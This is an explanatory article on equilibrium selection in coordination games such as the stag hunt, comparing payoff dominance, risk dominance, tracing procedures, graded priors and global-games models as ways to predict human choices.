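# Risk dominance and payoff dominance as priors for predicting human choices in coordination games

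## Coordination games and the problem of several equilibria

In a coordination game, each person does best by fitting in with what the others do, and there is more than one way to fit in. For example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and a team can settle into working hard or coasting. Game theorists call each of these stable patterns an equilibrium. The problem of equilibrium selection is to work out which one people will reach, or which one an observer should expect. Two criteria select an equilibrium from the payoffs alone. Payoff dominance favours the equilibrium that is best for everyone, and risk dominance favours the one that is safer for a player who is unsure what the others will do.

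### The stag hunt

Game theory studies situations in which people's choices affect one another. The outcome of such a situation may be one that nobody intended, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry. To describe the situation as a game, a theorist lists the players, the strategies available to each, and each player's payoff under every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number representing how much the outcome is worth to that player, usually an amount of money in laboratory experiments.

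Much of this literature uses an example from Rousseau, which *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes as its starting point. In it, hunters after a deer must each stay at their post, but a hunter who sees a hare within reach will run after it. In a two-person version, Ann and Ben choose between stag and hare at the same moment, without seeing each other. If both hunt stag, each gets 10. Whoever hunts stag alone gets nothing. Whoever hunts hare gets x, a number between 0 and 10, whatever the other does. In the table, Ann's payoff comes first.

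| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ann hunts stag | 10, 10 | 0, x |
| Ann hunts hare | x, 0 | x, x |

If Ben hunts stag, Ann gets 10 from stag and only x from hare, so stag is her best reply. If Ben hunts hare, she gets 0 from stag and x from hare, so hare is her best reply. The same holds for Ben. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined an equilibrium as a combination of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the rest. He proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, provided that players may also choose at random. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, test for an equilibrium by supposing that all players announce their strategies at once and asking whether anyone would want to change. Neither Ann nor Ben would if they announced the same strategy, but both would if they announced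 different ones. The stag hunt therefore has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, and both players prefer the one in which they hunt stag.

Now suppose Ann believes Ben will hunt stag with probability p. Stag is worth 10p to her on average and hare is worth x, so stag is the better choice only when p is above x/10, the game's threshold probability. With x = 2, she needs to be more than 20 per cent sure that Ben will hunt stag. With x = 9, she needs to be more than 90 per cent sure, and she gains only one extra point if he does.

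A third equilibrium lies exactly at the threshold, where each player hunts stag with probability x/10, leaving the other indifferent. It yields the odd prediction that players hunt stag more often as the hare gets more valuable. If either player's beliefs about the other change even slightly, that player has a reason to abandon the equilibrium.

Authors use different payoffs for their stag hunts, but the games are easy to compare because multiplying every payoff by the same amount doesn't change the threshold. Skyrms uses 4 for a shared stag and 3 for a hare, which is equivalent to x = 7.5. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, uses 2 and 1, or x = 5. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, replaces the hunters with a team of workers whose output depends on whoever tries least. High effort pays 5 if everyone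 makes it and 0 otherwise, and low effort always pays 3, so x = 6. Mailath states the threshold in terms of the chance that somebody slacks, and a worker will stick with high effort as long as that chance is no more than 0.4.

Hunting stag is riskier in a larger party. If one deserter is enough to lose the stag, Ann does better hunting stag only if the probability that all the others stay is above x/10. At x = 5, with nine partners who decide independently, each must be about 93 per cent likely to stay. Skyrms finds the same worry in David Hume, who thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand people never could.

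### Two games in which the payoffs help less

Some coordination games, unlike the stag hunt, have equilibria with identical payoffs. For example, suppose two people walking towards each other in a corridor get 10 each if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, and 0 if they choose differently and block each other. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Each person does best to choose the side they think the other is more likely to choose. Swapping the words "left" and "right" leaves the game unchanged, so no rule based only on the payoffs can favour one side. A forecast has to use something else, such as local habit or a feature that makes one option stand out (a focal point).

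Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, included a game of this form, with 1 for a match and −10 for a mismatch, and labelled it "unsolvable". He called a game solvable if players who took their strategies from different equilibria would still end up in an equilibrium. The corridor game fails this test because such players collide. The stag hunt fails it too, because it is not an equilibrium for one player to hunt stag while the other hunts hare.

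The battle of the sexes adds a conflict of interest. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants.

| | Ben goes to Luigi's | Ben goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to Luigi's | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting at either place is an equilibrium. Ann prefers Luigi's and Ben prefers Fabio's, but each would rather give way than eat alone. There is also an equilibrium in which both randomise, with Ann going to Luigi's two times in three and Ben one time in three. They then miss each other five times in nine, and each averages 2/3, less than the 1 that either gets by giving way. Each would average 1.5 if both obeyed a single coin toss, but they would first have to agree to obey it. Mailath, using the example of an employer and a worker settling a wage,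 observes that negotiating over which equilibrium to play is itself a bargaining game, so the original problem can recur.

Nash also gave an example of this kind, in which the players' payoffs are 1 and 2 in one equilibrium and 2 and 1 in the other. He called the game unsolvable but reported that empirical tests showed a tendency towards the first equilibrium. The first player loses more by deviating alone from that equilibrium, falling from 1 to −4, than from the other, falling from 2 to −1. Nash did not explain the tendency, but his remark is an early sign that people may favour one equilibrium even when the definition of equilibrium does not single one out.

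### Strategic uncertainty

Nash equilibrium limits what anyone can sensibly predict, as Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. If all the players believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one of them would do better by departing from it, and the forecast would fail. A forecast that everyone can believe must therefore be an equilibrium, and in a game with only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is the only candidate. In a game with two, the argument rules out every other combination of strategies but gives no basis for choosing between the two equilibria.

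Even the prediction that players will play one equilibrium or the other is a stronger claim than it looks. Mailath imagines one worker choosing high effort because he expects the rest to do so, while a colleague chooses low effort because she expects the rest to do that. Each choice is part of an equilibrium, but the team is not in one. The team can be in equilibrium only if the workers' expectations are correct, which raises the question of how they would become correct.

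Crawford uses the term strategic uncertainty for players' uncertainty about each other's choices. It can be severe even when players know everything else about the game. Suppose Ann knows all the payoffs, knows that Ben knows them too, and nothing in the game is random. She still has to guess what Ben will do, and he has to guess what she will do. Hunting hare therefore need not be a mistake or a sign of ill will. Skyrms contrasts the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other whatever the other does. A stag hunter gives up nothing by cooperating with another stag hunter, and the only danger is hunting stag alone. With Skyrms's payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner's probability of hunting stag is above 3/4, so a player who thinks the partner equally likely to hunt stag or hare should hunt hare.

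Talking beforehand should often solve the coordination problem in a small group. Mailath thinks that a small team playing the version with a constant safe payoff would agree on high effort and keep to it, but he reports an objection from Robert Aumann. If the payoff for slacking while the others work rises from 3 to 4, every worker gains from the others' effort, even one who intends to slack. Everyone then has a reason to promise high effort whatever they intend to do, so the promise carries no information. By contrast, when the hare is worth x whatever the partner does, a hare hunter gains nothing by misleading the partner. Small changes in the safe payoff can therefore change how informative a promise is while leaving both equilibria in place.

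### Convention

Outside the laboratory, people who face such a game have usually seen what others do. For predicting choices, a convention is the equilibrium that a group regularly plays and expects its members to play.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known analysis of convention in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes a convention in his sense as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and would have conformed to some alternative if the others had. Driving on the right in the United States fits this analysis well. Hare hunting fits less well, as another philosopher, Seumas Miller, noticed, because Lewis required that people who follow a convention also want the others to follow it, and a hare hunter does not care what anyone else hunts. Mailath uses the term more loosely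 to mean a symmetric equilibrium of a coordination game, one in which everybody does the same thing, which includes hare hunting. The looser sense is more useful for predicting what a group will do, because a village that always hunts hare is as predictable as a country that always drives on the right.

A convention lets a player estimate how likely others are to choose each action. In a town where nine in ten walkers keep right, a newcomer has a 0.9 chance of meeting someone who keeps right, well above the one half needed to make keeping right the better choice in the corridor. In a village where nine in ten people hunt hare, the chance of finding a partner for a stag hunt is 0.1. If x is 6, a newcomer there should hunt hare too, which helps sustain the convention.

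### What people play, what they would like, and what is best for them

These are easy to confuse, but an example from Myerson distinguishes two of them. The inhabitants of two islands meet in pairs every day and choose to be friendly or aggressive. Two friendly people get 50 each and two aggressive people get 20 each. If a friendly person meets an aggressive one, the friendly person gets 0 and the aggressor gets 40. This is a stag hunt in which aggression is the safe choice and yields more against a friendly partner than against an aggressive one. Friendliness has the higher expected payoff only if the probability that the partner is friendly is above the threshold of 2/3. People on one island expect friendliness and are friendly, while people on the other expect aggression and are aggressive. The payoffs are the same on both islands, and everyone is equally rational. Someone on the second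 island who becomes friendly while everyone else stays aggressive gets 0 instead of 20.

An observer who assumed that people play the equilibrium that is best for them would mispredict behavior on the second island every day, which is why Myerson warns economists against ruling out the worse equilibrium. It would also be wrong to infer from the islanders' aggression that they like being aggressive.

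Myerson can call the second island worse off because he holds preferences fixed and attributes the whole difference to expectations. He does this because a theorist who lets culture change what people want could claim to "solve" poverty by teaching the poor to love it. Someone observing a real village can't be sure that expectations explain the whole difference. The payoffs in an observer's model usually measure something like money or meat, but people also care about things the model leaves out. Villagers who hunt hare at x = 6 may all want stag but doubt one another, or they may enjoy hunting hare alone so much that a share of a stag is no improvement. An observer would see the same hunting in either case. A campaign to make everyone expect stag would help the villagers if they doubted one another, but would only bother them if they were content with hare.

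What people like can also differ from what is good for them, as when hunters love the chase but keep getting hurt in it. In the battle of the sexes, no single outcome is best for both players. Ann does better at Luigi's and Ben does better at Fabio's, so choosing between the two requires a judgement about fairness, which we can't infer from where they usually eat.

### A prior over equilibria

An observer who must make a prediction before anyone moves needs a prior, meaning the probabilities assigned to the possible equilibria or choices before seeing any behaviour. The crudest prior puts all the weight on one outcome, such as everyone hunting hare. A more cautious one spreads the weight, say 70 per cent on hare and 30 on stag. Observers with either prior would name hare if asked for one guess, but they would revise their predictions differently after seeing how people act.

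With x = 6 again, suppose a stranger arrives in a village that has either a stag convention or a hare convention, which nine villagers in ten follow. The stranger starts with the 70–30 spread in favour of a hare convention. The chance that the first villager hunts stag is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, below the threshold of 0.6, so the stranger hunts hare. But the villager hunts stag. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, raises the probability of a stag convention to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79, and the chance that the next villager hunts stag to about 0.74. This is above the threshold, so the stranger should now hunt stag. Someone who started out 100 per cent sure of a hare convention would still be 100 per cent sure after seeing fifty-one villagers hunt stag, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of a stag convention, which was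 zero.

It also matters whether a prior assigns probabilities to choices or to equilibria. If Ann and Ben are strangers who each independently hunt stag with probability one half, then half of all such pairs end up in neither equilibrium, and a prior over equilibria gives those outcomes no probability. A prior over choices is therefore safer for one-off meetings, though a prior over equilibria is usually enough for a group with a settled habit.

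A selection criterion on its own selects one equilibrium. Turning it into a probability distribution requires deciding how much weight it deserves, and theory offers little guidance on that. In the repeated laboratory games that Crawford modeled, groups usually settled into an equilibrium, and players became less uncertain about one another as they learned. But their early uncertainty had a lasting effect on the outcome each group reached. Crawford's model therefore predicts a probability distribution over final outcomes for a new group, even if the observer knows the payoffs and the learning process exactly.

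## How the two criteria are defined and justified

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined both criteria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), in which they tried to single out one equilibrium in every game. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. In the stag hunt, two stag hunters get 10 each and two hare hunters get x each, so stag is payoff-dominant for any x below 10. The size of the advantage doesn't matter, so stag is payoff-dominant whether x is 1 or 9.99.

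Risk dominance compares deviation losses. A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is the drop in payoff from switching strategy while the other player stays put. In a two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the two players' losses have the larger product. If d₁(s) and d₂(s) are the losses at equilibrium s, then s risk-dominates t when

d₁(s) × d₂(s) > d₁(t) × d₂(t).

A hunter who abandons a shared stag for a hare goes from 10 to x, a loss of 10 − x. A hunter who switches from hare to stag while the partner keeps hunting hare goes from x to 0, a loss of x. The products of the two hunters' losses are therefore (10 − x)² for stag and x² for hare. The two criteria agree when x is below 5, because stag is then risk-dominant, but they conflict when x is above 5 and hare is risk-dominant, with a tie at exactly 5.

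Large losses from deviating count in an equilibrium's favour because they give players a reason to stay. At x = 2, hunting stag earns 8 more than hunting hare if the partner hunts stag, and 2 less if the partner hunts hare. Hare therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the player thinks the partner is more than 80% likely to hunt hare.

Neither criterion selects an equilibrium in the corridor game. Each walker gets 10 in both equilibria, and the product of losses is 100 whether they keep left or right. The battle of the sexes also produces a tie. Neither restaurant is better for both people, and the losses are 2 and 1 at Luigi's and 1 and 2 at Fabio's, so both products are 2. But suppose Ben dislikes sitting alone at Fabio's, so that his payoff from doing so is −1 instead of 0. His loss from leaving Ann at Luigi's rises to 2, which raises the product there to 4 and makes Luigi's risk-dominant.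 Payoff dominance still selects neither restaurant, because Ann would still rather they both went to Luigi's and Ben would still rather they both went to Fabio's.

### What the product of losses measures

The product rule is easier to interpret in terms of threshold probabilities. Van Damme (2002) shows in *Strategic Equilibrium* that an equilibrium is risk-dominant exactly when the two players' thresholds for joining it add up to less than 1. In the stag hunt, each player's threshold for stag is x/10. The two add up to x/5, so stag is risk-dominant when x is below 5.

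Risk dominance also has a geometric definition. The two sides of a unit square represent the probability Ann assigns to Ben hunting stag and the probability Ben assigns to Ann hunting stag. At x = 6, both players want to hunt stag only if both probabilities are above 0.6, a region covering 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the square. Both want to hunt hare if both probabilities are below 0.6, which covers 36 per cent. In the remaining 48 per cent, one player wants to hunt stag and the other hare. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger region, which here is the one where both hunt hare.

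In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant choice is the one with the higher expected payoff when the partner is equally likely to make either choice. *Playing it Safe* (2023) uses this simpler test to explain risk dominance. With those odds, stag yields 5 on average and hare yields x. The test doesn't work for asymmetric games. In the battle of the sexes, Ann would choose Luigi's and Ben would choose Fabio's if each assumed even odds, which isn't an equilibrium.

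Risk dominance and caution about the worst case can select different equilibria. Hare guarantees x and stag guarantees nothing, so a player who cares only about the worst outcome hunts hare at every x above 0, but risk dominance selects stag at x = 2. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) calls an equilibrium "super-dominant" if it is at least as good as the other for everyone and each player's choice in it has the best worst case, with at least one of these properties holding strictly. The stag hunt has no such equilibrium, because stag has the higher payoff and hare has the better worst case.

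### The axioms

Harsanyi and Selten did not simply propose the product rule. They showed that it is the only rule satisfying four axioms, for two-by-two games in which each player would strictly lose by leaving either equilibrium alone. In van Damme's restatement, they are:

- *Completeness.* Either one equilibrium dominates, or the other does, or they tie.
- *Symmetry.* If the game treats the players alike but they prefer opposite equilibria, the equilibria tie.
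- *Best-reply invariance.* Two games with the same best replies to every belief have the same ranking.
- *Monotonicity.* If an equilibrium is ahead or tied, and one player's payoff there rises while every other payoff stays the same, that equilibrium is ahead.

The proof starts from the fact that a player's best replies depend only on that player's threshold, so best-reply invariance means that the two thresholds must determine the ranking. In the original battle of the sexes, Ann should go to Luigi's if the chance of finding Ben there is above 1/3, while Ben needs a chance above 2/3. These thresholds add up to 1, and the symmetry axiom requires a tie. For any other pair of thresholds adding up to 1, some symmetric game with opposed preferences has the same pair, so games with that pair tie as well. If dinner together at Luigi's then becomes more attractive to Ann or Ben, that person's threshold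 for Luigi's falls, the sum drops below 1, and monotonicity ranks Luigi's higher.

Best-reply invariance is the axiom to question, because payoff dominance violates it. Suppose that in a stag hunt with x = 4, each hunter gets a bonus of 7 whenever the other hunts hare. Two hare hunters now get 11 each, two stag hunters still get 10 each, and someone who hunts stag alone gets 7. Neither hunter can earn the bonus by changing their own choice, so the threshold for stag is still 0.4 and stag is still risk-dominant, but hare is now payoff-dominant. A theorist who thinks players consider only the consequences of their own choices will accept the axiom, while one who thinks players also ask which outcome would be best for them as a pair has a reason to reject it.

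### Money and utility

Both criteria are defined on utilities, which include any dislike of risk, but an observer usually knows only the amounts of money or meat. Suppose each hunter's utility is the square root of the amount received, so a second 5 adds less utility than the first. The threshold for stag is then √(x/10) instead of x/10. At x = 4 it rises from 0.40 to 0.63, which makes hare risk-dominant. The two equilibria tie at x = 2.5 instead of x = 5, so an observer who calculated with money would name the wrong risk-dominant equilibrium for every x between those values.

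This change does not affect payoff dominance, since 10 is still better than x for anyone who prefers more to less. Risk dominance does stay the same under a change of units. If we double all of Ann's utilities, her loss doubles at both equilibria, so both products of the players' losses double and their ranking stays the same. If we added the losses instead, the ranking would depend on the units we chose for each player's utilities.

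A preference for hunting hare alone has a similar effect. If the villagers value it at 2 extra units of meat, a game that appears to have x = 4 actually has x = 6, and the risk-dominant choice changes from stag to hare. If they value it at more than 6 units, hunting stag together is no longer an equilibrium.

### The full theory and the tracing procedure

Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory of rational play that recommends exactly one strategy to each player, gives nobody a reason to deviate, and applies to every game. They also required the recommendation to depend only on the game's mathematical structure, regardless of the setting. Under this requirement, left and right are interchangeable in the corridor, so the theory has both walkers choose at random, and they collide half the time. For the same reason, the theory selects the randomised equilibrium in the battle of the sexes.

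The book describes what ideally rational players would do and expect if they had no shared history, so nobody would use its solution to forecast behavior in a town where everyone already keeps left. Its arguments are not evidence about how people behave. In one experiment, reported in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, only half of the subjects chose the strategy from an equilibrium that was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

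For games larger than two-by-two, Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance by a procedure that models players gradually making up their minds, starting from rough beliefs about what the others will do. Suppose x = 6 and both players know that the game's solution is either "both stag" or "both hare". Ben doesn't know how likely Ann thinks "both stag" is, so he treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Ann would hunt stag only if her probability were above 0.6, so Ben starts by estimating a 0.4 probability that she will hunt stag. Ann reasons about Ben in the same way.

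The tracing procedure then moves the players from these starting beliefs to an equilibrium. At each stage, a player gives weight t to the other's current plan and weight 1 − t to the starting belief, and t rises from 0 to 1. With starting beliefs of 0.4, stag has an expected payoff of 4 and hare has 6, so both players plan to hunt hare. Hare is also the best reply to hare, so neither player changes plans as t rises, and the procedure ends with both hunting hare. In two-by-two games, the procedure always gives the same result as the product rule.

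The players' starting plans can also clash. Still with x = 6, suppose Ann begins 90 per cent sure that Ben will hunt stag, while Ben is only 50 per cent sure that Ann will. Ann then plans stag and Ben plans hare. As t rises, each gives more weight to the other's plan. The value of stag to Ann is 9(1 − t), which falls below 6 at t = 1/3, while its value to Ben is 5 + 5t, which passes 6 at t = 1/5. Ben therefore switches first, and both hunt stag. If Ann had started only 70 per cent sure, she would have switched first, at t = 1/7, and both would have hunted hare. If both would switch at the same t, this version of the procedure has no unique answer, so Harsanyi and Selten used a more elaborate logarithmic version to get one.

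### More equilibria and more players

With three or more equilibria, pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose one of three camps, and each gets the payoff shown in the row for their own choice and the column for the other's choice.

| Own choice | Other at A | Other at B | Other at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 10 |

Meeting at any of the camps is an equilibrium that gives each player 10. A player who leaves A for B while the other stays loses 10, but one who leaves B for A while the other stays loses only 6. The products of the two players' losses are 100 and 36, so A risk-dominates B. By the same calculation, B risk-dominates C and C risk-dominates A.

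*Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015) defines the risk-dominant equilibrium of a larger symmetric game as the one that beats every other equilibrium in pairwise comparison. The camp game has no such equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten handled ties among the remaining candidates by running the tracing procedure from an even mixture of them. This selects an equilibrium, but it abandons the simple rule of picking the safer one.

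Equilibria can also be compared by how confident players must be in each other. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's choice is a best reply whenever the player believes, with probability at least p, that the others will play their part. Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, used this idea to extend selection results to games with many actions. In the stag hunt at x = 6, the lowest such p is 0.4 for hare and 0.6 for stag. In the camp game it is 0.625 for each camp, so the measure ranks the camps equally instead of producing a cycle. Güth and Kalkofen (1989) also replaced risk dominance with a ranking that can't cycle, based on how much doubt each player can tolerate before leaving an equilibrium. But players tolerate different amounts of doubt, and van Damme notes that the selected equilibrium can depend on how the theorist combines these amounts.

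With more than two players, different versions of risk dominance can select different outcomes. If a stag hunt needs all n hunters, Harsanyi and Selten's starting beliefs give each of the others an independent probability of 1 − x/10 of hunting stag. Stag is then risk-dominant if (1 − x/10)ⁿ⁻¹ is greater than x/10. A model in which players observe the payoffs with slight noise selects stag only if x is below 10/n. With two hunters, both rules put the boundary at x = 5. With ten hunters, the boundaries are about 1.76 and 1, so if a hare is worth 1.5, the first rule selects stag and the second selects hare. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* reports a more general finding by Kim that several selection criteria agree in two-player, two-strategy games but differ with more players. Anyone forecasting a crowd's behaviour therefore has to specify which version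 of risk dominance they are using.

### Which criterion comes first

When the criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance. They assumed that rational players can rely on collective rationality. Both hunters would hunt stag if they trusted each other, both would like to have that trust, and both know this. Harsanyi and Selten's theory therefore selects stag even at x = 9.

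One of van Damme's examples shows how collective rationality can undermine itself in larger groups. Cara can take an option that pays everyone 1, or let Ann and Ben choose between two plans. If they both choose the first plan, all three get 2. If they both choose the second, Ann and Ben get 3 and Cara gets nothing. If they choose differently, nobody gets anything. The equilibrium in which Cara lets them choose and they pick the first plan is better for everyone than the one in which she takes the sure 1. But if all three can reason as a group, so can Ann and Ben, who would do better by switching to the second plan together, so Cara has good reason to take the sure 1.

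With only two players, there is no smaller group to defect, and it seems natural that they could talk and agree on stag. Robert Aumann's objection to relying on such talk came up earlier with Mailath's team of workers. It is easiest to see in the game from his *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), shown in the table with Ann and Ben as the hunters.

| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
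|---|---|---|
| Ann hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Ann hunts hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Stag is payoff-dominant. A player who deviates alone loses 1 from the stag equilibrium and 7 from the hare equilibrium. The product of the two players' losses is 49 for hare and 1 for stag, so hare is risk-dominant. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag with probability above 7/8.

Suppose Ann promises to hunt stag. If she means it, she wants Ben to believe her, because she gets 9 if he hunts stag and 0 if he doesn't. If she plans to hunt hare, she still wants him to believe her, because she gets 8 if he hunts stag and only 7 if he hunts hare. She would make the promise in either case, so Ben learns nothing from it. If he wasn't already more than 7/8 sure that she would hunt stag, he should still hunt hare. Ann can work this out too, so an agreement to hunt stag gives neither of them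 a new reason to do so. The argument depends on a hare hunter getting more when the other player hunts stag, whereas in the basic stag hunt a hare hunter gets the same payoff either way.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call a promise self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Ann's promise is self-committing but not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument forceful but still expect talk to help the hunters considerably in coordinating on the stag. They also observe that people lie less and question each other less than game theory suggests they should.

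Suppose Ben at first thinks that Ann is equally likely to plan on stag or hare, and that everyone planning on stag says so. If a fraction f of those planning on hare also promise stag, the probability that a promise is true is 1/(1 + f). This exceeds the 7/8 Ben needs to choose stag only if f is below 1/7. Aumann's conclusion therefore holds even if only one in seven of the people planning on hare would falsely promise stag. For Ben to choose stag, the fraction who lie would have to be smaller than that, which is a demanding standard of honesty for strangers.

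Farrell had earlier raised a subtler objection, quoted in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998). He found Aumann's argument compelling if Ann chooses her move before her message, but less clearly so if she speaks first. A speaker who is still undecided and expects to be believed does best by promising to hunt stag and then doing so. Experiments give each side some support. Charness found promises highly effective when they came before the choice of move, while Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, found agreements fragile in games with Aumann's structure.

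Harsanyi and Selten discussed Aumann's argument in the postscript to their book and conceded that free communication might not lead players to the payoff-dominant equilibrium. They wrote that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential "must explicitly incorporate it into one's concept of rationality". This makes the priority of payoff dominance an assumption about what rational players are like, which someone with a different view of rationality can reject. Harsanyi later rejected it, and in a passage that Charness quotes, he credits Aumann's arguments with convincing him to "use only risk dominance as choice criterion among different equilibria". In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) dropped the priority of payoff dominance. He also replaced pairwise comparisons, which can produce cycles, with a single comparison of all the equilibria.

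### From a criterion to a prior

Harsanyi's new theory estimates a "theoretical probability" for each equilibrium from the strength of the players' incentives, then selects the most probable one. An observer could skip the selection and use the probabilities as a prior. Simpler methods of building a prior also exist, and they can give very different numbers. The table shows the probability that each of four priors assigns to the stag equilibrium.

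| x | Certainty, by payoff dominance | Certainty, by risk dominance | In proportion to the loss products | By basin of attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A prior that is certain of one equilibrium is convenient when a researcher needs one prediction per game. *General Social Agents* (2025) used a slightly modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure in this way, as a benchmark for a large set of games. Among the games with several symmetric equilibria, the procedure selected a payoff-dominant equilibrium in 328 and a risk-dominant one in 1,026. Because 41 per cent of the selected equilibria involved randomising, the procedure did not always predict with certainty what each player would do. The prior can also change abruptly when payoffs change only slightly. Under risk dominance,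 raising x from 4.99 to 5.01 lowers the probability of stag from 1 to 0.

Smooth weights avoid the jump. The simplest version gives each equilibrium a probability in proportion to its product of deviation losses, so at x = 6 stag gets 16/(16 + 36), or 0.31. Another version uses the logit formula, which turns a difference in payoffs into a probability. At even odds, stag is worth 5 − x more than hare, and the formula gives stag a probability of

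1 / (1 + e^(−(5 − x)/τ)).

The temperature τ controls how sharply the probability responds to the payoffs. At x = 6, the probability of stag is 0.27 if τ is 1 and 0.45 if τ is 5. The definition of risk dominance does not fix τ, so an observer has to estimate it from behaviour or guess. The payoff units also matter, because doubling all the payoffs while keeping τ the same pushes the logit probabilities towards 0 or 1. It does not change the weights from the loss products.

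Game theorists also use the logit formula to select an equilibrium. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which each player's choice probabilities follow the formula, given the other players' probabilities. At an infinite temperature, every player chooses evenly at random. Gradually lowering the temperature to zero traces a path that leads to a single equilibrium in almost every game. Stopping at a positive temperature gives a prior over choices that suits one-off meetings.

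The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which a group ends up there. Suppose members of a large village meet in random pairs, and whichever choice is earning more gradually spreads. If more than x/10 of the villagers hunt stag at the start, stag earns more and takes over; otherwise hare does. If every starting share is equally likely, stag takes over with probability 1 − x/10, or 0.4 at x = 6. This equals Harsanyi and Selten's starting belief because both calculations treat all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely and use the same threshold. The even spread is a strong assumption. If villages always start with at least half of their members hunting stag, and every share from one half upwards is equally likely, stag's probability at x = 6 rises to 0.8.

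In the corridor, the smooth weights and the basins both give left and right a probability of one half. This is a better forecast than the randomised solution of the 1988 theory, which also contains one half, because an observer with this prior expects the walkers in a settled town to keep to the same side but doesn't know which. Watching a few of them will usually show which side it is.

The differences between the graded priors also shrink as evidence comes in. In the village where nine people in ten follow the local convention, seeing one villager hunt stag multiplies the odds of a stag convention by nine. If x = 9, an observer who starts from the basin of attraction has prior odds of 1 to 9 and reaches even odds after one such sighting, while an observer who starts from the loss products has prior odds of 1 to 81 and needs two sightings.

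## Models in which noise or private information selects an equilibrium

Harsanyi and Selten derived risk dominance from axioms about how an ideal theory should rank equilibria. Three papers in 1993 instead added a small disturbance to games with more than one equilibrium, and in two-by-two games only the risk-dominant equilibrium remained as a prediction. In one paper the players see the payoffs slightly inaccurately, and in the other two they occasionally make mistakes. Economists who defend risk dominance as a forecast usually rely on these results, so it matters how much the results depend on the kind of disturbance.

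### A small error in what each hunter sees

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Carlsson and van Damme studied what they called global games, in which payoffs vary at random and each player observes them with some error. In the stag hunt, suppose the value of a hare, x, changes from day to day, and Ann and Ben each estimate it separately. On rare days, one choice is better whatever the partner does: stag if x is below 0, and hare if x is above 10.

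Suppose both hunters follow the rule "hunt stag if my estimate is below k". If Ann's estimate is exactly k, Ben's is as likely to be above hers as below it, so she gives him an even chance of hunting stag. Hunting stag is then worth 5 to her on average, and hunting hare is worth k. The rule makes sense for both only if a hunter at the cutoff is indifferent, which requires k = 5.

This shows that a cutoff of 5 is an equilibrium. A stronger result is that no other strategy survives if each hunter rules out bad choices, then rules out choices that are bad given what the other has ruled out, and so on. Morris and Shin (2000) work through the steps in *Global Games* for a pair of investors whose game is equivalent to the stag hunt. Suppose the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and every value of x was equally likely beforehand. Anyone who sees more than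 10 hunts hare. If Ann sees 9, there is a 24 per cent chance that Ben saw more than 10, so stag is worth at most 7.6 to her, and she hunts hare too. The same reasoning rules out stag for every estimate above about 8.5. Once both hunters know that, they can rule out stag above 7.5, then 6.9, then 6.4, and the limit keeps falling towards 5. The same argument, starting from the days when x is below 0, rules out hare for every estimate below 5.

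Shrinking the errors doesn't move the cutoff, but it takes more rounds of reasoning to reach it. Five rounds bring the limit down to about 6 when the standard deviation is 1, but it takes about forty when the standard deviation is 0.1. Few people would reason that far, and Morris and Shin don't suppose that they do. They point out that a player who assumes even odds and picks the better option will act the same way. They offer this as a shortcut for economists to find the outcome, and it doesn't explain why a real hunter would start from even odds.

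The model also yields a prior probability for each choice. When x = 6 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each hunter has a 16 per cent chance of seeing a value below 5 and hunting stag. Both hunt stag about 3 per cent of the time, and they choose differently about 27 per cent of the time. As the errors shrink, the chance that a hunter chooses stag at x = 6 falls to zero.

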